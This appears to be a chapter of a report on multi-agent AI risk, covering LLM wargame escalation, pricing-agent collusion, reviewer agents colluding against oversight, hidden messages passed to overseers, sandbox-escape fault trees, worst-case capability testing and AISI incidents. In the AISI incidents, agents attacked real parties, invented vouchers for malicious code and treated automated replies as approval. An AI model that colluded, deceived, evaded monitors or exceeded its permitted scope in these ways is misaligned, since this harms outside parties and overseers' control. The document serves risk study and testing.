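A **commitment problem** arises when a deal would work only if both sides kept a promise that one of them will later want to break. In the earlier case where both sides know that A has a 60% chance of winning, suppose A will settle for 45 only if B's agent also shares its live stock data. With the data, A would have a 90% chance of winning any similar dispute later, and B would have to pay 75 to settle it instead of 45. A can promise not to use the data, but B cannot enforce the promise. If B expects two more disputes, settling now costs it 45 plus an extra 30 in each later dispute, or 105 in total, compared with 75 for going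 to court. B therefore goes to court, although both companies would be better off if B could believe the promise. Agents may find it especially hard to make such promises credible, because an owner can change an agent's instructions overnight.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed recent experiment on conflict between language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The simulation occasionally replaced a side's action with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

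No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Conflicts escalated faster when both sides' threats were credible, so credible threats don't necessarily deter. Payne also mentions research suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. That would solve a commitment problem but make an accident harder to stop.

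Deadlines had a large effect. Claude won all its games against other models without a deadline and 33% with one, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Each played only 12 such games, so the percentages are rough. Players in a wargame are also expected to fight, so the models' behaviour is weak evidence of what they would advise in a real crisis. But the result is a good reason to test agents under time pressure. In an older study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), models ran eight simulated countries, and all five models tested escalated to some degree, even when peaceful options were available.

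### How repetition sustains collusion

In collusion, agents cause harm by cooperating. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without claiming that agents have human-like intentions. Agents can fall into this pattern without exchanging messages if they interact repeatedly.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If the firms compete, the equilibrium price is 1.33 and each earns 0.08 per round. If they all charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20. If one firm cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and each rival's profit falls to 0.08.

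If the firms met only once, each would have a reason to undercut. Now suppose they meet every day, and every firm charges 2.05 until somebody undercuts, then charges 1.33 for ever. Let $\delta$ be the weight a firm gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's. Undercutting brings 0.34 today and 0.08 on every later day, while holding the price brings 0.20 every day. Holding is at least as good if

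$$\frac{0.20}{1-\delta} \ge 0.34 + \frac{0.08\,\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta \ge \frac{0.34-0.20}{0.34-0.08} \approx 0.54$$

A firm that discounts profits by 10% a year and changes its prices daily has a daily discount factor $\delta$ of about 0.9997, well above the threshold for sustaining collusion. Faster agents make collusion easier to sustain because the punishment arrives sooner.

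The threat works only if rivals notice the price cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the calculation to a market where they notice with probability $\rho$. With the same profits, the threshold becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{0.14}{0.14 + 0.12\rho}$$

At $\rho$ = 0.5 this is 0.70, and at $\rho$ = 0.1 it is 0.92. Hiding prices makes collusion harder, but a patient enough firm may still collude. Competition law generally requires an agreement, and in this model there isn't one.

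### What pricing agents do

Lee let four inexpensive models set the prices in this market: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a small DeepSeek model. Lee instructed each agent to maximise its long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could see one another's past prices but could not communicate. Lee tried 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. The table shows results for some of these combinations. Each figure is the mean increase in profit over the competitive level, as a share of the increase a monopoly would achieve.

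| Agents in the market | Share of monopoly gain | Mean price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The four GPT agents produced the worst result for customers. Their mean price was far above the monopoly price, yet they earned less than they would have by competing, because so many customers stopped buying. In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini, the price stayed at the agents' opening price of 3.00, with the same effect. The monopoly price is therefore not an upper limit on what customers might pay.

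When different models shared a market, the agent that raised the price was rarely the one that gained most. Gemini tended to keep the price high while Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and took more of the sales. A regulator who looked for the most profitable firm could easily miss the one whose agent had raised the price.

Keppo and colleagues ran a similar market with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, ten times per condition. Two agents instructed to value future profits charged 22% more than the competitive price, while two instructed to consider only the current round charged almost exactly that price, as the theory predicts. The increase was 10% when one agent of each kind competed, and 7% when both valued future profits but only one could see its rival's past prices.

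Prices were highest with three sellers and fell when a fourth and a fifth joined, but the extra competitors probably did not end the collusion. Keppo and colleagues reported price increases of 36% for three agents, 11% for four and 3% for five, but they measured all three against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. In Lee's market, which has the same demand and costs, the competitive price for four sellers is 1.33. Against that price, the four agents' increase is about 23%, and a similar calculation for five gives about 15%.

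How a company connects a model to its market can matter as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. When agents set a price every round and saw the full history of rivals' prices, customers kept 15% of the value of the trade. Customers kept 95% when agents saw only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds. In a second market, either hiding rivals' prices or summarising the history roughly halved the price increase.

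Hiding rivals' prices doesn't reliably keep prices low, though. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices worked out from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and followed its rival in raising them. It earned 71% of the profits late in the run. Bichler and colleagues ran each such mixture only once, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often.

### When agents check each other

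Collusion is most dangerous when the agents are supposed to check one another. Hammond and colleagues point out that many proposals for making AI safe, such as having one model supervise another, assume that the models won't cooperate against the people relying on them.

Suppose two coding agents swap roles every day, one writing and the other reviewing, and each day's work contains one fault. To encourage careful reviews, the company that runs them gives the reviewer one point for reporting a fault and takes five from the writer. If both agents always report, each loses four points every two days, whereas neither loses any if both always stay silent. A reviewer that breaks the silence gains one point today but loses five tomorrow, when the other agent starts reporting too. Staying silent is therefore better for both agents whenever $\delta$ is above 0.2, which makes mutual silence easier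 to sustain than the sellers' high price.

Collusion can do more damage than shared errors. With a $\beta$ of 10%, the hospital's three checkers would all miss one error in 1,000. If they colluded, they would let through every error they had a reason to hide, however skilled they were. Testing each checker alone on planted errors wouldn't reveal this, because the checker would have nobody to protect. The hospital would have to test them together, under the same rewards they have in actual use.

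Agents might also collude even if they meet only once. An agent facing a copy of itself could cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Some decision theorists defend this reasoning, according to Hammond and colleagues. Agents can also communicate secretly. In a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer in 26% of attempts, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. How much secrecy agents need depends on how closely people are watching. In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents cooperated without anyone having planned it.

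### Are language models really players?

The calculations above assume that agents weigh their options and pursue their goals consistently, but there is good evidence that language models often don't. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave pairs of GPT-4 agents one of two sets of instructions, with 21 runs for each set. Both sets told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but one added a warning against undermining profitability, while the other mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. The agents set prices above the competitive level in both cases, but their prices were much higher with the warning, even though the market was the same. GPT-4 is old, but the researchers report that their main findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

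Lee's results also fit poorly with the model of repeated pricing, in which the fear of punishment keeps prices high. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude responded to a new undercut with a price cut of their own only about one time in five. Their prices may have stayed high mostly because the agents had stopped changing them. The GPT agents' written plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay close to their rivals' prices.

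The threat of punishment may still influence some agents. When Fish and colleagues rewound their simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. So agents' written concerns can affect their behaviour, though nobody knows whether the agents reason as the theory assumes.

Defenders of game theory reply that it was never meant to predict an agent's next move. Keppo and colleagues use equilibrium as a benchmark and don't claim that their agents compute it. Bichler and colleagues say that the theory of repeated games shows which outcomes agents could sustain, but not which they will reach. Knowing which outcomes agents could sustain is often enough for worst-case analysis. If two reviewers would profit from staying silent, the analyst has found a scenario worth testing, and the system's owner may be able to remove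 it by changing the incentives.

The reply is weaker when people treat the worst equilibrium as a limit on the damage, because it limits only what agents do once each has settled on its best response to the others. Lee's GPT agents never settled, and everyone in their market did worse than in the competitive equilibrium. To find an upper limit, an analyst has to consider everything the agents could do, including actions that would not be sensible. In Lee's market that limit came from the rules, which capped prices at 5, and for the purchasing company it comes from the spending limit.

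Simulations have the opposite weakness. They can show that an outcome is possible, but they can't rule out a worse one. An analyst should vary the models, instructions, deadlines and information, and look at the worst run as well as the average. The average for four Gemini agents doesn't show that four runs froze at 3.00. If that outcome had a 5% chance in each run, a set of 20 runs would miss it 36% of the time.

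## Estimating the probability of rare failures

The company deciding whether to isolate its agents needs to know whether the chance of a breach is above about 2.2%. It has no record of past breaches from which to estimate that chance, and most catastrophic failures lack such a record too. An analyst can instead break the failure into smaller events, estimate the probability of each and combine the results, or run the system many times and extrapolate from what happens.

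### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the failure and works back to the events that could cause it. An AND gate means every event below it has to happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Suppose the company puts its agents in a sandbox, adds a program that monitors them and keeps an engineer on call. To break into an outside system in a given year, the agents have to attempt it, get out of the sandbox and finish before anyone stops them. These three conditions meet at an AND gate. The last two can each come about in two ways, so each has an OR gate below it. The probabilities are invented:

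| Condition | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The agents attempt a break-in | They attempt it at least once in the year | 0.10 |
| They get out of the sandbox | Somebody has misconfigured the sandbox | 0.04 |
| | The agents find an unknown flaw | 0.01 |
| Nobody stops them in time | The monitor misses the attempt | 0.10 |
| | The engineer responds too late to an alert | 0.20 |

If the events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate adds them and subtracts the overlap:

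$$P(X \text{ or } Y) = P(X) + P(Y) - P(X)P(Y)$$

The chance of getting out is therefore 0.04 + 0.01 − 0.0004 = 0.0496, and the chance that nobody stops the agents is 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.28. The annual chance of a breach is 0.10 × 0.0496 × 0.28 ≈ 0.0014, or about 1 in 720.

A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is just sufficient to cause the failure, so that removing any one event prevents it. The most likely of this tree's four cut sets consists of an attempt, a misconfigured sandbox and a late response from the engineer. Its probability is 0.10 × 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.0008, more than half the total. The two cut sets that include the misconfiguration make up about 80% of the risk, so the company should check its configuration before it looks for unknown flaws.

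Short cut sets need particular scrutiny. Suppose the sandbox and the monitor accept the same administrator password, and there is a 2% chance that the agents obtain it. An attempt plus the password is now enough for a breach. This cut set has a probability of 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, which is more than all the other cut sets combined, and it raises the chance of a breach to about 1 in 300. The original tree did not include this common-cause failure. To find such failures, the analyst has to check what each pair of safeguards has in common.

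### Event trees

An event tree runs in the opposite direction. It starts from an initiating event, here the attempted break-in, and branches according to whether each safeguard works. With the original numbers and no shared password, the tree has four outcomes:

| What follows the attempt | Probability per year |
|---|---|
| The sandbox holds | 0.0950 |
| The agents get out and the engineer stops them | 0.0036 |
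| The agents get out and the engineer is too late | 0.0009 |
| The agents get out and the monitor raises no alert | 0.0005 |

The last two rows add up to the same 0.0014, but the company knows about the breach in the third row. If it ends that breach within a day but takes thirty days to discover the other, and harm grows steadily with time, the unnoticed breach contributes about 17 times as much to the expected loss.

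The company can use the second row to check its numbers. The tree predicts a near miss only about once in 280 years, so two in the first year would be strong evidence that some of the probabilities are far too low.

According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree. Reactor engineers had a great advantage over people analysing agents because they knew roughly how often components such as valves failed.

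### Bayesian networks

The calculations above assume that the safeguards fail independently. This is a poor assumption for agents, because an agent skilled enough to escape a sandbox is probably also better at avoiding a monitor. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models still assume independence. Part of the reason is the number of possible correlations to estimate, which is 10 for five uncertain quantities and 45 for ten.

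A Bayesian network can represent such dependence. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables whose arrows point to it. Suppose the company isn't sure how skilled its agents are:

| Agents' skill | Probability | Chance of getting out | Chance that nobody stops them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Low | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

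On average, the agents get out 5% of the time and nobody stops them 28% of the time, much as before. If the two were independent, both would happen with probability 0.05 × 0.28 = 0.014. With skill in the network, the probability is

$$0.5 \times 0.09 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.01 \times 0.06 = 0.0228$$

so a breach is about 1.6 times as likely.

The network can also work backwards from evidence. If the agents get out of the sandbox during a test, the chance that they are highly skilled rises from 50% to 0.045 ÷ 0.05 = 90%. The chance that nobody would stop them then rises from 28% to 46%, although the test did not involve the monitor or the engineer.

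Bayesian networks have two drawbacks for multi-agent systems. The arrows can't form a loop, so two agents that react to each other need a separate set of variables for every time step. The probability tables also grow quickly. For a variable that depends on ten others, each with two states, someone has to supply probabilities for 1,024 combinations.

### What a clean test can show

Testing seems to avoid this guesswork. Suppose a company tests an agent 3,000 times and sees no failures. If the chance of failure in each run is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

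$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For $n$ = 3,000, the bound is about 0.1%. At that rate, a million uses of the agent would lead to 1,000 failures. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. A bound of one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure. Even this may be too few. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with a billion people running agents, a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen many times.

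The bound also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that testers recognise every failure. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in multi-agent systems.

Suppose the 3,000 agents work in groups, each with its own message board, and anything one agent discovers reaches its whole group. Each group then fails as a whole or not at all, so the testers have only as many independent observations as there are groups.

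| Arrangement of 3,000 agents | Independent observations | Upper bound on the chance that a group fails |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 groups of 10 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 groups of 100 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 3 groups of 1,000 | 3 | 63% |

Real groups will usually fall somewhere between independence and complete dependence. If testers don't know where, and they see no failures in three groups of 1,000, they can only claim that the probability of failure is below 63%.

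Testing agents separately doesn't help if they can communicate in use. Suppose one agent in 2,000 finds a serious flaw in its sandbox, but runs out of time before it can exploit it. In 3,000 separate runs, one or two agents would probably find the flaw and none would cause harm, so the test would record no failures. With 1,000 agents on a shared message board, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is $1 - (1 - 1/2000)^{1000}$, or 39%, and the others can then exploit it. The 0.1% bound from the separate runs applies only to agents working alone.

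Testers also need to confirm that runs meant to be separate are separate, because agents can find an unauthorised channel, as they did in the July 2026 attack.

### Making rare failures common

Because runs without failures provide so little information, researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each run. In importance sampling, they deliberately make failures more common, then correct the estimated probability to account for this.

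*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a version of this method for single queries. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to make it unsafe, collect responses from the altered model, and weight each response by how likely the original model is to produce it, relative to the altered one. Suppose 50 of 500 responses are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated probability is 50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers report that they can estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples. At that failure rate, 500 responses from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

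The estimate will be too low if the original model has ways of failing that the unsafe version rarely shows. The method also causes many failures on purpose, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns may be dangerous if the failures are severe. This is a minor problem when the failures are harmful text that nobody will read, but a major one when agents have working tools.

According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), searching directly for inputs that make a model fail can show where and how it fails, but not how likely people are to encounter the failure. The search can still establish that a scenario belongs on the list of failure scenarios, which is often more urgent for worst-case analysis than estimating the scenario's probability.

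### Extrapolating from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures without having to cause them. A query that gets a safe answer in one test may still have, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful one, which they call the query's elicitation probability. For a specified harmful answer, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, even when it is far too small to estimate by sampling.

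Most of the danger comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, suggests how fast they should rise. Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and assume that, for high scores, the score exceeded by one query in $n$ lies on a straight line:

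$$\ln \frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$. In practice, this means that $-\log p$ shrinks by a constant factor every time the number of queries rises tenfold. Here is an invented example in which it halves:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | $-\log_{10} p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 8 |
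| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 | 0.5 |

A test of 1,000 queries covers the first two rows, and the rest are forecasts. The worst query in the test had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. In a deployment of a million queries, the worst would cause harm about a third of the time, so a developer who saw only the test result might underestimate the risk.

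Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability in 86% of cases. Across all their combinations of test and deployment size, the figure was 72%, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. In a safety test, underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

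They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and varied the standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no instruction in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a forecast matters most.

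These results depend on the test queries coming from the same source as later queries. Attackers who adapt to the model break this assumption, as do users who find new uses for it. The forecast is also sensitive to chance because it comes from a line fitted to ten points, and the test may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the relationship is linear. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while popular models answer billions of queries.

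They also tested models that worked alone. For agents that communicate, an analyst would have to treat a whole group's run as one query, and she can't calculate its chance of failure from word probabilities. The most promising substitute may be a score for how close each run came to failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* extrapolates from scores of this kind and fine-tunes models to make the forecasts more accurate.

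### Two proposals for modelling AI risk

Experiments can rarely supply every probability in a tree or network, so somebody has to estimate the rest. At their workshop, Jackson and colleagues compared two proposals for doing this.

Murray and colleagues' scenario-based method estimates expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. If 50 attackers make 20 attempts each, 2% succeed and each success costs 500,000 dollars, the expected damage is 10 million dollars a year. If AI then raised each factor by half, no single change would look dramatic, but the expected damage would rise by a factor of 1.5⁴, to about 51 million dollars a year.

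The other proposal, from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), is a way to judge whether a risk has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as pausing a deployment. It would break a vague threshold into measurable variables, such as the volume of fraudulent emails and the quality of the tools that detect them, and connect these in a Bayesian network.

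| | Scenario-based estimation | Bayesian network for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Past attacks, benchmark scores, expert estimates | The same, plus tests by simulated attackers and data on defences |
| Output | A range for expected damage per year | The probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable |
| Use of experts | Two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between | Estimates weighted by each expert's confidence, then updated with data |
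| Validation | Experts review the values | Tests of the network's structure, coverage and predictions |

The methods differ less mathematically than their names suggest, because the scenario-based method also uses Bayesian networks for its calculations. To illustrate the weighting in the table, suppose an expert estimates that an attack succeeds 20% of the time and is confident enough for her estimate to count as ten observations, two of them successes. If two of the next 40 real attempts succeed, the new estimate is (2 + 2) ÷ (10 + 40), or 8%.

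*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* contains the most detailed worked estimates from this period. The researchers modelled nine kinds of attack and asked cybersecurity experts about one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. Each had to give 50 estimates of how AI would change the factors in the model. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them.

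The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and the disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert's estimate was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one would hope, but others barely widened theirs.

For the other eight attacks, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. On the ransomware attack, which both the human experts and the model assessed, the model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the method multiplies the factors, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. Participants at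 the workshop also worried that the method is circular, since the models supplying the estimates are the same kind of system whose risk people want to measure.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. In the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The researchers attribute this partly to estimates that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the simulated experts' ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's and so lowered the average. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

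Even a perfect estimate of expected damage would have limited use in worst-case analysis. The researchers note that the damage from an attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare disasters account for much of the total, and that experts find such tails hard to estimate by intuition. They suggest modelling the tail separately and reporting the probability that damage exceeds a given amount.

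### Are the numbers worth having?

Some workshop participants doubted that such poor data justify detailed models, because extra detail can make guesses look like measurements. Mylius raises a more fundamental objection, on which STPA is based, that a list of component failures leaves out interactions between components. For example, a fault tree built from such a list would put the probability of an overdose from the hospital's timing error at zero.

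An analyst can add a branch for files written in the wrong order once she has thought of it, but routes she hasn't thought of also add to the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the company's tree omits a route to a breach that agents would take in 10% of years. This adds 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 to the estimate of 0.0014. If the company improved its safeguards until the known routes had a combined probability of one in a million, the total would still be about 1 in 1,000. A calculated probability is therefore not credible if it is much smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong.

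Defenders of numerical estimates reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make the same assumptions, only less visibly. In the nine cyber scenarios, for example, anyone who thinks the number of attackers is wrong can change it and see how the result changes, which labels such as "high" and "medium" don't allow. Jackson and colleagues also point out that two models may give different estimates of the total damage even when the same safeguard would reduce it most in both. In the company's fault tree, the hardest number to estimate is the chance that agents attempt a break-in at all. But every cut set includes an attempt, so changing that number changes all their probabilities by the same factor, and checking the configuration is still the better use of resources.

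A comparison like this can still be correct when the estimates for the safeguards share large errors, but whether the system can be declared safe depends on the absolute probability of failure, including failure by routes that nobody has listed.

How to validate a risk model is the hardest open question from the workshop. Analysts can check flood models against centuries of floods, but they need AI risk models before enough catastrophes have happened to check them against. They can still test parts of a model, for example by measuring how much AI helps novices with one step of an attack. They can also vary each input to see which ones change the conclusion, and record the evidence for every assumption. Most participants thought analysts should update a risk model when new evidence appears, such as a more capable AI model or an unfamiliar kind of attack, without waiting for a scheduled review.

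## Testing agents under worst-case conditions

Testers can measure some of the inputs to a risk model, such as whether agents can break into a well-defended network. Ordinary use is weak evidence of such abilities, because a released model refuses many dangerous requests that it might carry out for someone who finds a way past its refusals.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the usual behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI was about to release, with an estimate of what an attacker could get out of it. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the release version scored about 0% because it refused to answer. A copy that they had trained to comply, and to do better at biology, scored higher than human experts, who got roughly 20%.

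In capability elicitation, testers try to find out what a model could do at its most dangerous. They remove safeguards, add tools, allow more time or train the model further. If the model then succeeds at a task, it has the ability, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such a result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since a more skilled tester might have succeeded.

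### What each choice is evidence for

| Choice | Worst-case setting | What the result is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The most capable version, or one trained towards harm | What an attacker with similar skill and money could make of it |
| Tools and access | Specialist software, internet, a starting point inside the network | What agents can do once they have that access |
| Safeguards | Filters and monitors switched off | What happens if the safeguards fail or someone bypasses them |
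| Number of agents | As many as will run together, with the same shared files | Whether failures arise between agents |
| Run length | Until the agents succeed or stop making progress | What they can do with that much time and money |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The agent had to take administrative control of the company's research systems without any login details. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In a December 2026 test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

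A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve trials may still fail sometimes. If its chance of success in each trial is $p$, its chance of succeeding in all twelve is $p^{12}$, which is below 5% when $p$ is less than about 78%. So the true success rate under the test conditions is very probably above 78%.

A shorter time limit alone could have changed the conclusion. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so at least six of the 11 runs would have counted as failures if AISI had stopped each one after a day. AISI has also found that raising the limit on computation changes how fast the leading models appear to be improving.

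Other conditions made the task easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and there was no security team to respond. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. The result is therefore evidence about agents already inside a network nobody is watching. AISI thinks larger budgets, better tools or human help could improve the models' performance. So the test may underestimate the models' abilities, even if it overestimates the danger to a company with alert security staff.

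To test the hospital's four agents for the timing error, the tester creates worst-case conditions by delaying the strength worker so that the rate worker always reads the old file. The tester then sends the finished library to pumps with no patients attached. Because the feared failure is an accident, the test doesn't require removing a safeguard or making a model more capable.

### Training a model towards harm

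Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to test modified versions of them, because anyone can download such a model and train it further, and the developer can't recall it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore argues that a rigorous assessment has to include changes a malicious party could feasibly make to the model.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero. For biology, they also trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

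OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a model it had already judged to be below its "High" danger level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. It scored below o3 on every hacking test, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. If the worst version of gpt-oss is no more dangerous than o3, then gpt-oss is also below the "High" level. OpenAI's safety advisory group accepted this conclusion, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

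The argument depends on how well the researchers imitated an attacker. They had OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match, and none of the several other methods they tried raised the hacking scores by more than four percentage points. But they concede that their training data were limited and their tools simple. Many of the failures came from poor time management or giving up on promising approaches too soon, and better software around the model might fix some of that. Wallace and colleagues also cite work in which agents did better by delegating tasks to subagents. They didn't test a team of agents, so their worst-case estimate applies only to a single agent.

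An estimate like this also becomes outdated, because the model's weights stay the same after release while attackers' tools and training methods improve. Comparing each new model only with those already available can miss cumulative risk, since a series of releases could each add a little risk and together cross a dangerous threshold. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

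### The UK institute's tests of 2026

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous cyber activity, and left the agents connected to the live internet so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

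In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The programmer Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the agents' live internet access and disabled filters. AISI accepts that its test design contributed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and an error in the instructions for some runs made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. But nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and in some runs an agent went outside the task even though it had the information to solve it as intended.

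These runs were not independent, so they don't give a reliable failure rate. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 runs (3%) with GPT-5.6 Sol. But one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. The testers thought they were running separate agents, but the agents had become a multi-agent system through the internet. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to one sustained line of activity by one agent.

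AISI then tested a similar attack in simulation, without internet access and again with the classifiers off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the agent received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on simulated outside software in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though its result is less reliable than it appears because AISI gave it fewer runs.

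Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally carried out a complete attack. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a human probably hadn't written the reply. This problem could easily recur in companies where one agent approves another's requests.

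### Testing groups of agents

Most tests of this kind study agents one at a time. AISI gave each agent its own task, and the collaboration it found in July was an accident. The few deliberate tests of groups are small or short. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested groups of at most 30 assistants, Lee's pricing markets had four agents and ran for 200 rounds, and Payne's crisis games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average.

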